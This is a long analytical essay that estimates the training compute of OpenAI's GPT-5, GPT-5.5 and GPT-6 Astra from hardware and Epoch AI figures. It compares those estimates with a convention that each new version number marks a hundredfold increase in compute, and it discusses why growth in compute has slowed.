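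*GPT 5* gives a guess of about 114 trillion tokens for the training data. With 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, that implies about 66 billion active parameters, close to the 60 billion rumoured for GPT-4o. Neither the token count nor the rumour comes from OpenAI.

A small model can still take a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. In an online discussion of GPT-5, one commenter described a possible model with 250 billion active parameters. Pretraining it on 300 trillion tokens, ten times the usual amount for that size, would take 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than GPT-4.5 probably used. The commenter thought that much text was unlikely, but the example shows that Epoch AI's figure depends on assumptions about model size and data that only OpenAI can check.

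Even in that extreme case, GPT-5 would have fallen well short of the roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP required by the convention. Adding an equal amount of reinforcement learning compute would bring the total to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half the target. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 used 2.4 times GPT-4's compute, about a fortieth of the hundredfold increase implied by its name, and would have been called GPT-4.2 under the version formula.

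Performance improved much more than that ratio suggests. Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4, when compute grew about 67-fold, and found dramatic gains both times on tests that people considered important in each period. The tests were different, so nobody can say that the two steps were equal, but customers had good reason to see GPT-5 as a new generation.

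Other companies' best models had not grown much either. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. The largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but they did not always produce the best models. At that rate, a run in August 2025 would have used about 50 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less

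Epoch AI explains that until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Reasoning methods then made it possible to use more compute effectively in post-training. Tripling post-training compute helped a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

Scaling up post-training cost far less than scaling up pretraining. For a model like GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used round numbers of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling post-training would add $4 million, while tripling pretraining would add $400 million.

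Epoch AI estimated that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still match the original model. In the example, pretraining falls to $20 million, post-training stays at $2 million, and the total drops from $202 million to $22 million. It warned that the factor of ten was rough, because it was based on limited data and varied from test to test.

With that saving, 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining would have been enough to match GPT-4.5. GPT-5 used more than that, an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, leaving compute to improve on GPT-4.5 in work such as coding and search.

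This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it chose to. Applying the same methods to GPT-4.5 should have produced an even better model. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had too little time to do this. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, and a large model is slow and expensive to experiment on because it has to work through each practice problem itself. Developers also need time to write and collect good practice problems.

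Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 had probably been an earlier attempt at GPT-5. It concluded that OpenAI put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model and released the result as GPT-5.

Running costs may have mattered too. Epoch AI was unsure how much, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then a smaller one to imitate it (distillation).

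Nobody at OpenAI confirmed this account, but the company's limited supply of chips makes it more plausible. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He told Transformer that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, half of what the convention required, would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments.

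Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5, including experiments, therefore probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, although the final training run used less.

### The forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025, a year before GPT-6 Astra came out, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, mainly because developers could not keep improving models through post-training with little compute. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months. At that point, tripling post-training compute would double total training compute. Epoch AI doubted that such growth could continue for much more than a year, after which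 companies would have less reason to limit pretraining.

OpenAI would also have many more chips. Altman had promised well over a million GPUs by the end of 2025, though Epoch AI expected some to be older chips. The first parts of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, were also opening. Companies had kept building data centres while their training runs grew slowly, which left room for a sudden jump in training compute.

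The prediction set a low bar compared with the convention. GPT-4.5 took roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while under the convention the number 6 stood for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, several hundred times as much. Even a hundredfold increase over GPT-5's actual compute would have been 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. You did not expect anyone to complete a new pretraining run of even 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

Epoch AI saw two ways its forecast could be wrong. Good text and practice problems might be harder to obtain than it assumed, which would limit how much compute a training run could put to good use. And if OpenAI used a large model to write training material for a smaller GPT-6, the total could depend on whether it included the compute used to train the large model, which was debatable.

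## GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It called Astra's training run its largest ever but gave no compute figure. An estimate based on the hardware is about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 37 times GPT-4's total, with a plausible range of about 25 to 150 times. If each new number meant a hundredfold increase, GPT-6 would have used 10,000 times GPT-4's compute.

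### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI told reporters that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said this was the company's first run on more than 100,000, but he declined to discuss the model's size or architecture. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no figures for compute, parameters or tokens.

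Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said the company used the 100,000 GPUs for pretraining, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). Any compute for reinforcement learning would be additional.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". Blackwell is the generation of NVIDIA chips after the H100, and an NVLink72 system is a rack that connects 72 of them. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) gives the correct number of GPUs in its headline, but its text misreports the figure as 100,000 "server racks".

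That many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs. At roughly 140 kilowatts per rack, they would draw 14 gigawatts, while the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Taking the rack count literally would also greatly change the estimate of Astra's compute. A 90-day run would use 5.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 2,700 times GPT-4's total, which would largely justify the name GPT-6.

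### An estimate from the hardware

There seems to be no published estimate of Astra's compute, and none of the ten analyses in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* between 18 September and 3 December 2026 covers the subject. The figures below are therefore an original calculation that nobody at OpenAI has confirmed.

A Blackwell GPU of this type has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16. Assuming 40% utilisation and a run of 90 days:

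100,000 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 40% × 90 days ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The running time and the number format are the least certain inputs. If OpenAI used the 8-bit format FP8, the chips would have worked twice as fast.

| Running time | BF16 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | FP8 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 25 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 49 |
| 3 months | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 37 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 74 |
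| 4 months | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 49 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 99 |
| 6 months | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 74 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 148 |

There is little public information about how long the training run took. *GPT-6* (Thompson, 2026), a regularly updated page of notes on the model, dates pretraining from about January to about July 2026. Six months is probably too long, because the model had probably been through a good deal of reinforcement learning by 1 August. By then, an internal version of Astra had already solved open problems in mathematics, and Altman had been demonstrating the model to officials in Washington.

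Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, so some of the training must have happened after that. OpenAI could, however, have added recent text late in a run that began earlier.

In March, Altman said that OpenAI was using the first Stargate site, in Abilene, to train what he hoped would be the best model in the world. Thompson thinks this was GPT-6, but it could equally have been GPT-5.5, which came out the following month. If it was GPT-5.5, it was using at least some of the site's chips in the spring, so two to four months is a better guess for how long Astra's pretraining took.

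The other inputs matter less. Utilisation of 30% would lower every figure in the table by a quarter, and 50% would raise it by a quarter. "More than 100,000" could mean 110,000 or 130,000. Each Blackwell GPU contains two pieces of silicon, which some analysts count separately. If OpenAI had counted that way, every figure would be half as large, but the 72 in NVIDIA's product name refers to whole GPUs.

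If reinforcement learning took 10% to 200% as much compute as pretraining, the range Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5, it could raise the three-month BF16 estimate from 37 times GPT-4's total to between 41 and 111 times. The longer running times in the table partly allow for this, since OpenAI may have kept training Astra on the same chips after pretraining ended.

Epoch AI would surely grade this estimate Speculative, but that grade's margin of error, a factor of 30 either way, seems too wide here because the number and type of chips are known. GPT-4's total is also uncertain by perhaps a factor of 2, which affects every multiple in the table.

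### Why the number format matters now

FP8 is faster because its numbers are short, with at most 256 possible values each. Multiplying them takes less circuitry, and the chip moves half as much data as it would with 16-bit numbers.

An FP8 operation counts as one FLOP, just as a 16-bit operation does, but takes about half the chip time. With the same 100,000 chips running for the same three months, OpenAI could have reached 37 times GPT-4's total without FP8 or 74 times with it. OpenAI has not disclosed which precision it used.

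This problem hardly arose with the earlier models. The V100s that trained GPT-3 and the A100s that trained GPT-4 had no FP8 mode, so those models' totals consist mostly of 16-bit operations. Comparing an FP8 total for Astra with GPT-4's mixes two kinds of operation. One correction is to count each FP8 operation as half, so that the total reflects the chip time a run took. The estimates for Astra then fall to between 25 and 74 times GPT-4's total.

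I don't think that correction is obviously right, because an operation's value depends on how much the model learns from it. If training in FP8 reaches the same loss with the same number of operations, each one contributes as much as a BF16 operation and should count in full. Developers usually keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision, so a real run falls somewhere between the two columns of the table. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 aggressively at low precision, so Astra's run probably used a good deal of FP8.

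The ambiguity will soon get worse with Rubin, the NVIDIA generation after Blackwell, because FP8 on Rubin is about 4.4 times as fast as BF16 rather than twice as fast. Two estimates for the same run could then differ more than fourfold, even with the same hardware and dates, if one uses the FP8 speed and the other uses the BF16 speed.

### If Astra reuses its layers

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", or a looped transformer. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, describes this as running information through the same block several times, so that more of the reasoning happens inside the model. OpenAI did not mention the technique in its launch announcement. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the model "lightly looped" on launch day, but a week later Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still referred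 to "architecture rumors".

In an ordinary Transformer, each token passes once through a stack of layers. A looped model feeds the output of some layers back into the same layers before it produces a result. 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an explainer from a Chinese technology outlet, cites a 2025 Google paper, *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. The paper found that a model with k layers, looped L times, comes close to an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. For example, a 24-layer model looped four times would perform much like a 96-layer model on those tasks while storing only a quarter as many layers.

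Looping saves parameters, and therefore memory, but the chips still do the arithmetic on every pass. The 6ND rule misses the extra passes. A corrected version is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D × (1 − s + s × L)

Here s is the share of active parameters that sit in the repeated layers, and L is the number of passes through them. Take an invented model with 1 trillion active parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. The plain rule gives 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If half the parameters are in layers that each token passes through three times, the bracket equals 2 and the true total is 1.2 × 10²⁷. (Developers can save some of this by running the backward pass only for the last few loops. Each skipped loop then costs 2 FLOP per parameter instead of 6.)

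Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the report by saying that the company's most advanced models, including Astra, perform a computation at most twice as deep as GPT-4's. The 6ND rule could still be wrong by more than a factor of 2, because his limit compares Astra with GPT-4, not with the number of layers Astra stores. If Astra stores as many layers as GPT-4, looping can at most double the arithmetic. If it stores half as many, looping could quadruple it.

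None of this affects the estimate from the hardware, because a chip that runs for 90 days performs the same number of operations whether or not the layers repeat. But if Astra's parameter and token counts leaked, as GPT-4's did, putting them straight into the old rule could give a total well below the true one.

### Spud, Mythos and Grok 4

GPT-5.5 was probably OpenAI's first big increase in pretraining since GPT-4.5. In early April remarks that Thompson quotes, Brockman described a model code-named Spud as "a new base, as a new pre-train" and said it brought together about two years of research.

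When GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, outsiders disagreed about whether it was Spud. Sceptics thought Spud might be a larger model that OpenAI had not yet released. The press had reported on 24 March that Spud had only just finished pretraining, and a month seemed very short for the reinforcement learning and safety testing that had to follow, given that OpenAI had spent about seven months on GPT-4 after training it. The price also suggested a smaller model. GPT-5.5 cost developers $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.4, while Anthropic was charging $25 and $125 for Claude Mythos, its own large new model.

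Brockman later confirmed that GPT-5.5 was Spud. Either pretraining had ended earlier than the reports implied, or OpenAI had become much faster at the steps that follow it. The amount of compute used in the run is still unknown.

Outside estimates for both Spud and Mythos centre on about 10²⁷ FLOP. They start from the chips that each company could have had and contain no inside information about the models. One calculation assumes that a leading company could devote 300 megawatts to a single run in late 2025, enough for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Either cluster has a peak of about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in FP8:

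4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 40% × 3 months ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A lower estimate for Mythos is based on Rainier, a cluster of about 500,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon built for Anthropic. If Anthropic used a third of the chips for three months at 30% utilisation, the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.5, although both assume the same format and running time.

The higher estimate for Spud, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is consistent with OpenAI's description of Astra's run as its largest ever. It exceeds the 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP calculated for Astra only because it assumes FP8, while the Astra figure assumes BF16. In FP8, a three-month run on Astra's hardware comes to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

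Brockman's remark also narrows the range for Spud. If Astra's training run was the first to use more than 100,000 GPUs, Spud cannot have used 200,000 H100s. On 100,000 H100s, three months of training in FP8 would give about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs it would give nearly as much as Astra's run. GPT-5.5 therefore probably used between 30 and 75 times GPT-4's compute if its pretraining lasted about three months, and less if the run was shorter or used more BF16.

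In 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Only the lowest estimate for Astra is that small. Larger runs may be missing from the list, because Epoch AI can include only runs for which it has enough information, and the companies with the largest clusters have published very little.

### Two whole numbers, at most one step

From GPT-4 to GPT-6 the name rose by two whole numbers, but compute rose by about one hundredfold step at most. Putting each estimate into the version formula shows how far the names have drifted:

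| Model | Estimated multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple the name would stand for | Number the compute would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | about 13 | 10 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | about 2.4 | 100 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 to 75 | 1,000 | 4.7 to 4.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 to 150 | 10,000 | 4.7 to 5.1 |

Astra would have needed roughly 70 to 400 times as much training compute as it used to reach the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that the convention assigns to a GPT-6. Uncertainty about running time or number format is far too small to explain this gap. Reaching that figure would have taken 100,000 Blackwell GPUs more than 60 years in BF16, or more than 30 in FP8.

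Astra is closer to what people once expected of GPT-5. Transformer calculated in 2025 that a GPT-5 on the old trend would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, and most combinations in the hardware table reach that amount.

The increase is larger when measured from GPT-5. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Astra took about 16 times as much on the three-month BF16 estimate and between 10 and 62 times as much across the range, so even the highest estimate is well below a hundredfold increase.

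### What the number tracks now

OpenAI had a working model of Astra before it settled on a number. According to a report by The Information that Thompson reproduces, the company had still not decided on 1 August whether to call it GPT-6 or another member of the GPT-5 series, such as GPT-5.7. Under the version formula, GPT-6 implies four times as much compute as GPT-5.7. Pretraining was already over, so the same run could have been given either name.

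The choice of 6 was probably a judgement about what the model could do, and about how OpenAI wanted to present it. Brockman told reporters that Astra was a "generational leap". The scores in OpenAI's announcement support that on some tests much more than on others:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle environments) | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| SRE-Bench (working out what compiled software does) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
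| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a mixture of tests) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

OpenAI ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 through software with two changed settings, which it said better matched real use, so the gap in scores may not come entirely from the model. The two models scored almost the same on the mixed index. Raschka considered Astra the best model he had used but noted that it was not far ahead on the independent indexes.

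The numbers after the decimal point have even less to do with compute. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, then GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 four weeks apart in February and March. If a new whole number means a hundredfold increase in compute, each increase of 0.1 would mean about 1.6 times as much, and the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 would mean about 16 times as much. OpenAI can hardly have pretrained a new, larger model every month. Most of these releases were probably existing models with more or better post-training.

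GPT-5.5 is an exception. If it took about 10²⁷ FLOP, that was 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, or about 12 times at the low end of GPT-5.5's range. Either increase fits the old rule, which called for at least a tenfold increase with each half step. This may well be a coincidence, since the previous two releases were GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and 5.5 was the next number anyway.

The pattern continued after Astra. By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two top models on its index of AI capabilities. Under the convention, the new number would mean a 2.5-fold increase in compute less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out. On Astra's 100,000 GPUs, a run 2.5 times as large as a three-month one would take more than seven months. OpenAI could have used more chips, but further post-training is a much simpler explanation.

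The name "Astra" may now be a better guide to scale than the number. The Information described Astra as a new class of model alongside Sol, Terra and Luna, the classes of the GPT-5.6 generation. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. Price is a poor measure of size because it also depends on the hardware and on how much profit the company wants, but a higher price would make sense if Astra uses more parameters per token. The digits have become ordinary software version numbers, in which a new whole number marks a release that OpenAI considers major.

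### Did Epoch AI's forecast hold?

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It almost certainly did, since OpenAI called Astra's training run its largest ever, which would naturally include GPT-4.5 in the comparison.

The number and type of chips also suggest that Astra used more compute than GPT-4.5. Brockman's statement means that GPT-4.5 used no more than 100,000 GPUs, probably H100s, which are about 40% as fast as Blackwell GPUs. At the same utilisation and in the same number format, GPT-4.5 would have had to train at least 2.5 times as long as Astra to match its compute. That is barely possible if GPT-4.5 trained for 165 days, the top of Epoch AI's range, and Astra for only two months. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a third of the three-month BF16 estimate for Astra.

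Epoch AI's explanation is harder to verify. It expected companies to run out of easy gains from post-training and then raise the whole compute budget. Astra's large pretraining run fits that account, but OpenAI has not published how it divided the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", which does not correspond clearly to either stage.

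Epoch AI also thought that training compute would probably return to its earlier trend, but the evidence is less favourable to that prediction. Epoch estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth from GPT-4's release would have brought the largest run to about 270 times GPT-4's compute by September 2026, and fourfold growth to about 120 times. Astra reaches 120 times only if its training run was long and used FP8. Compute rose quickly from GPT-5 to Astra, but mainly because GPT-5 had used so little.

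Josh You expected nobody to complete a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, which now looks slightly too cautious. Astra passed that mark in 2026 if its pretraining lasted four months, or two months in FP8.

Epoch AI's doubt about whether to count the compute of other models that help with training also applies to Astra. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. An estimate based on the 100,000 GPUs used for pretraining may leave out the compute those supervising models used.

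## Why the early steps were quick and the later ones slow

OpenAI released GPT-3 only 15 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 followed 34 months later. By September 2026, 42 months after GPT-4, OpenAI had probably still not reached the next hundredfold increase in training compute with GPT-6 Astra. Much of the difference arose because GPT-2 was far smaller than what OpenAI could already train, so the jump to GPT-3 mostly used existing capacity. For later models, OpenAI had to wait for more chips, faster chips or longer runs.

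### How fast compute grew

To compare steps of different lengths, it helps to turn each ratio into growth per year:

yearly growth = compute ratio^(12 ÷ months)

years per hundredfold = ln 100 ÷ ln(yearly growth)

| Step | Months between releases | Compute ratio | Growth per year | Years per hundredfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 8 | 24 (12 to 48) | about 120-fold | 1.0 |
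| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 15 | 160 (80 to 300) | 58-fold (33 to 96) | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 67 (34 to 134) | 4.4-fold (3.5 to 5.6) | 3.1 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 23 | 13 (7 to 22) | 3.8-fold (2.8 to 5.0) | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 42 | 37 (25 to 150) | 2.8-fold (2.5 to 4.2) | 4.5 |

The range for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 allows for an error of a factor of 2 either way in GPT-4's total. Even with that error, growth per year fell by at least a factor of 6 after GPT-3. The later decline, from 4.4-fold to 2.8-fold, is much less certain because the ranges overlap.

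The slowdown after GPT-4 looks somewhat larger when growth is measured between the dates training ended rather than between release dates. By that measure, training compute grew as much as 6.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 2.5-fold a year from GPT-4 to Astra. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release, while Astra's pretraining probably ended only a month or two before its release.

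In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. That is about 11.5-fold a year, or a hundredfold every 1.9 years. At that pace, a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have appeared around February 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-4.5 with about 13 times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold growth a year would have taken 2.9 years to produce the hundredfold model, until January 2026, and fourfold growth would have taken 3.3 years, until July 2026.

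Later studies support the slower rates. Epoch AI examined models released up to May 2024 and recommended four- to fivefold a year as the best summary of growth in training compute. For OpenAI's largest models, compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2017, with a 90% range of threefold to tenfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives fivefold, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on Epoch AI's data.

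OpenAI's 2018 estimate was higher partly because its series ended with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Epoch AI found that AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master alone distort the trend, making growth look faster before them and slower afterwards. Most of the two programs' compute went into simulating games.

### Catching up with the largest runs

Large-scale training came later to language models than to other kinds of AI. From the middle of 2017, the training compute of the ten largest language models at any given time grew much faster than that of AI models in general. This growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3, though the date of the slowdown is uncertain (90% range April 2019 to December 2021). By then, language models had caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind, which Epoch AI thinks is why growth slowed.

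OpenAI's own models show how much of the jump to GPT-3 was catching up. By April 2019, only two months after GPT-2 came out, OpenAI had used about 33 times GPT-2's compute on its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five. The ratio between GPT-2 and GPT-3 therefore splits into two parts:

33 (catching up with OpenAI Five) × 4.7 (going beyond it) ≈ 157

The growth beyond OpenAI Five took 13 months, a rate of about 4.2-fold a year. By this measure, OpenAI's largest training runs were already growing at the ordinary rate in 2020. The other 33-fold came from giving a language model the kind of resources that OpenAI had previously given to a game-playing system, which a company can do only once. The systems compared are very different, but the result fits the wider trend well.

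Epoch AI suggests a similar explanation for AI as a whole. Before about 2018, researchers used far less computing power in their experiments than they could have, so they had plenty of room to scale up. Going much beyond 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed. Epoch AI is not confident in this account, but the GPT series fits it. GPT-2 took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, which 100 V100 chips could have done in less than ten days at the speed OpenAI later achieved with GPT-3.

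After GPT-3, growth was close to the general trend. Starting from GPT-3's total, fourfold growth a year gives about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and fivefold growth gives about 2.9 × 10²⁵. The usual estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵, lies between them. A forecaster in 2020 would have had a wider range to consider. Epoch AI notes that data from before GPT-3 would have supported any rate from threefold to sevenfold a year, which gives 7 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

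### Where the increases came from

An increase in training compute has to come from more chips, faster chips, better utilisation or a longer run. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's hardware figures, but it later shared some with researchers studying energy use. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that each V100 chip ran at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, about 20% of its peak and well below the utilisation outsiders usually assume.

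The figure of 10,000 chips was inferred from an NVIDIA press release. At the measured speed, that many chips would have trained GPT-3 in 14.8 days.

| Factor | GPT-3 | GPT-4 (leaked) | Astra (estimated) | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 (assumed) | 25,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Peak 16-bit speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 8 |
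| Utilisation | 20% | 34% | 40% (assumed) | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Length of run in days | 14.8 (calculated) | 95 | 90 (assumed) | 6.4 | 0.95 |
| All four multiplied | | | | 69 | 36 |

The longer run contributed the most to GPT-4's increase. OpenAI also used more and better chips, but these alone account for only about a sixfold increase. Between GPT-4 and Astra, the chips improved much more and OpenAI used four times as many, but the length of the run probably contributed nothing. If Astra's run had been 6.4 times as long as GPT-4's, its compute would have been more than 200 times GPT-4's.

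GPT-3 needed about 148,000 chip-days and GPT-4 about 2.4 million, a 16-fold increase. These totals are much more certain than GPT-3's split between chips and days, which is a guess. If OpenAI used 5,000 V100s, the run took 30 days, and GPT-4's increase came from five times the chips and 3.2 times the duration. Patterson and colleagues point out that 1,000 chips running for 20 weeks would have used the same amount of energy. In that case, the whole increase came from the number of chips, and GPT-4's run was shorter than GPT-3's.

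For large models in general, the largest source of growth in training compute has been the number of chips. Epoch AI found that since 2018 this number has grown about 1.7-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold for the length of runs and 1.4-fold for the speed of each chip. Utilisation has improved by perhaps 1.1-fold a year, though that estimate is based on only 22 models.

### What another hundredfold takes

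A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 means about 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To reach it in 95 days at 40% utilisation, a company would need 640,000 H100s, or 256,000 of the newer Blackwell GPUs, running in BF16. Faster arithmetic or a longer run reduces the number:

| Chip and number format | Chips for 95 days | Chips for nine months |
|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 640,000 | 220,000 |
| H100, FP8 | 320,000 | 110,000 |
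| Blackwell, BF16 | 256,000 | 89,000 |
| Blackwell, FP8 | 128,000 | 44,000 |

Astra's 100,000 GPUs would have needed about eight months in BF16, or four months in FP8.

The newer chips did not exist in 2023, and 640,000 H100s would have drawn about 1.1 gigawatts, based on Epoch AI's figure of 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and supporting equipment. A data centre of that size takes about two years to build. A company that decided to build one when GPT-4 came out would have had it in the spring of 2025, and would then have needed several months to train and test the model. For this reason alone, it is hard to see how a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute could have come out less than two and a half years after GPT-4.

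Better utilisation cannot help much. Even at 50%, the top of the usual range, a 95-day run would need about 510,000 H100s.

### Why runs do not last for years

Repeating the 6.4-fold increase in duration would lengthen a run from 95 days to about 20 months. A company could do this, but would probably get a better model by starting later.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain this with a simple model. A developer has to finish by a fixed date, T, and chooses when to start, S. Starting early gives more training time, while starting late gives access to better hardware. If the compute a developer can buy improves at a continuous rate g per year:

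compute by the deadline = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

H₀ is the starting rate at which the budget buys compute. The total is highest when the run's length, T − S, equals 1/g, so the best run gets shorter as progress gets faster. The same reasoning applies if budgets grow or better training methods make each FLOP more useful.

| What improves while the developer waits | Rate per year (g) | Longest useful run |
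|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

Suppose that hardware, methods and budgets all improve at these rates, and two developers finish training on the same day, one after 13 months and the other after 6.5. The longer run has twice as much time, but the developer who started later gets 2.7 times as much useful computation per day. The shorter run therefore gets about 36% more useful computation in total.

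The developer may also be able to add new chips while the model trains. Growing budgets are then less of a reason to delay, since the developer can spend new money on the run as it arrives. The training method is harder to change partway through, so the prospect of better methods is still a reason to start late. Taking all of this into account, Sevilla and colleagues put the limit at 10.2 months.

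These results depend heavily on how fast training methods improve. The model's rate comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found a 44-fold improvement over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, for image recognition. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation using a rate of threefold a year and got a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% range from 6.1 to 14.2.

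The model also assumes that developers buy their chips. A developer who rents a small share of a large cloud should wait almost until the deadline and then rent many chips for a short time. OpenAI rents most of its computing power, but its largest runs occupy whole sites, so it cannot count on finding several times as many chips at the last minute.

According to Epoch AI, the longest training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and on that trend they will reach the limit around May 2027. If total compute now grows fivefold a year, it would grow about 3.6-fold a year once runs stop getting longer. A hundredfold increase would then take 3.6 years rather than 2.9, unless companies add chips faster.

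Astra probably trained for two to four months, so OpenAI was not yet close to this limit. It could have trained longer, but that would have delayed a product and kept 100,000 GPUs from other work.

### What each step cost

The cost of a training run can mean either the rental value of the chips during the run or the price of building a site large enough to hold them all. People often confuse the two. A site with 100,000 H100s costs about $5 billion to build, while three months of its time is worth about $500 million.

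The table gives rental values. The hourly prices are rough market rates, and GPT-2's chip-hours are calculated on the assumption that its hardware was as fast as GPT-3's.

| Model | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Rental value of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23,000 | $1.50 | $34,000 |
| GPT-3 | 3.6 million | $1.50 | $5 million |
| GPT-4 | 57 million | $1 | $57 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 185 million | $2 | $370 million |
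| GPT-6 Astra, three months | 216 million | $3 | $650 million |

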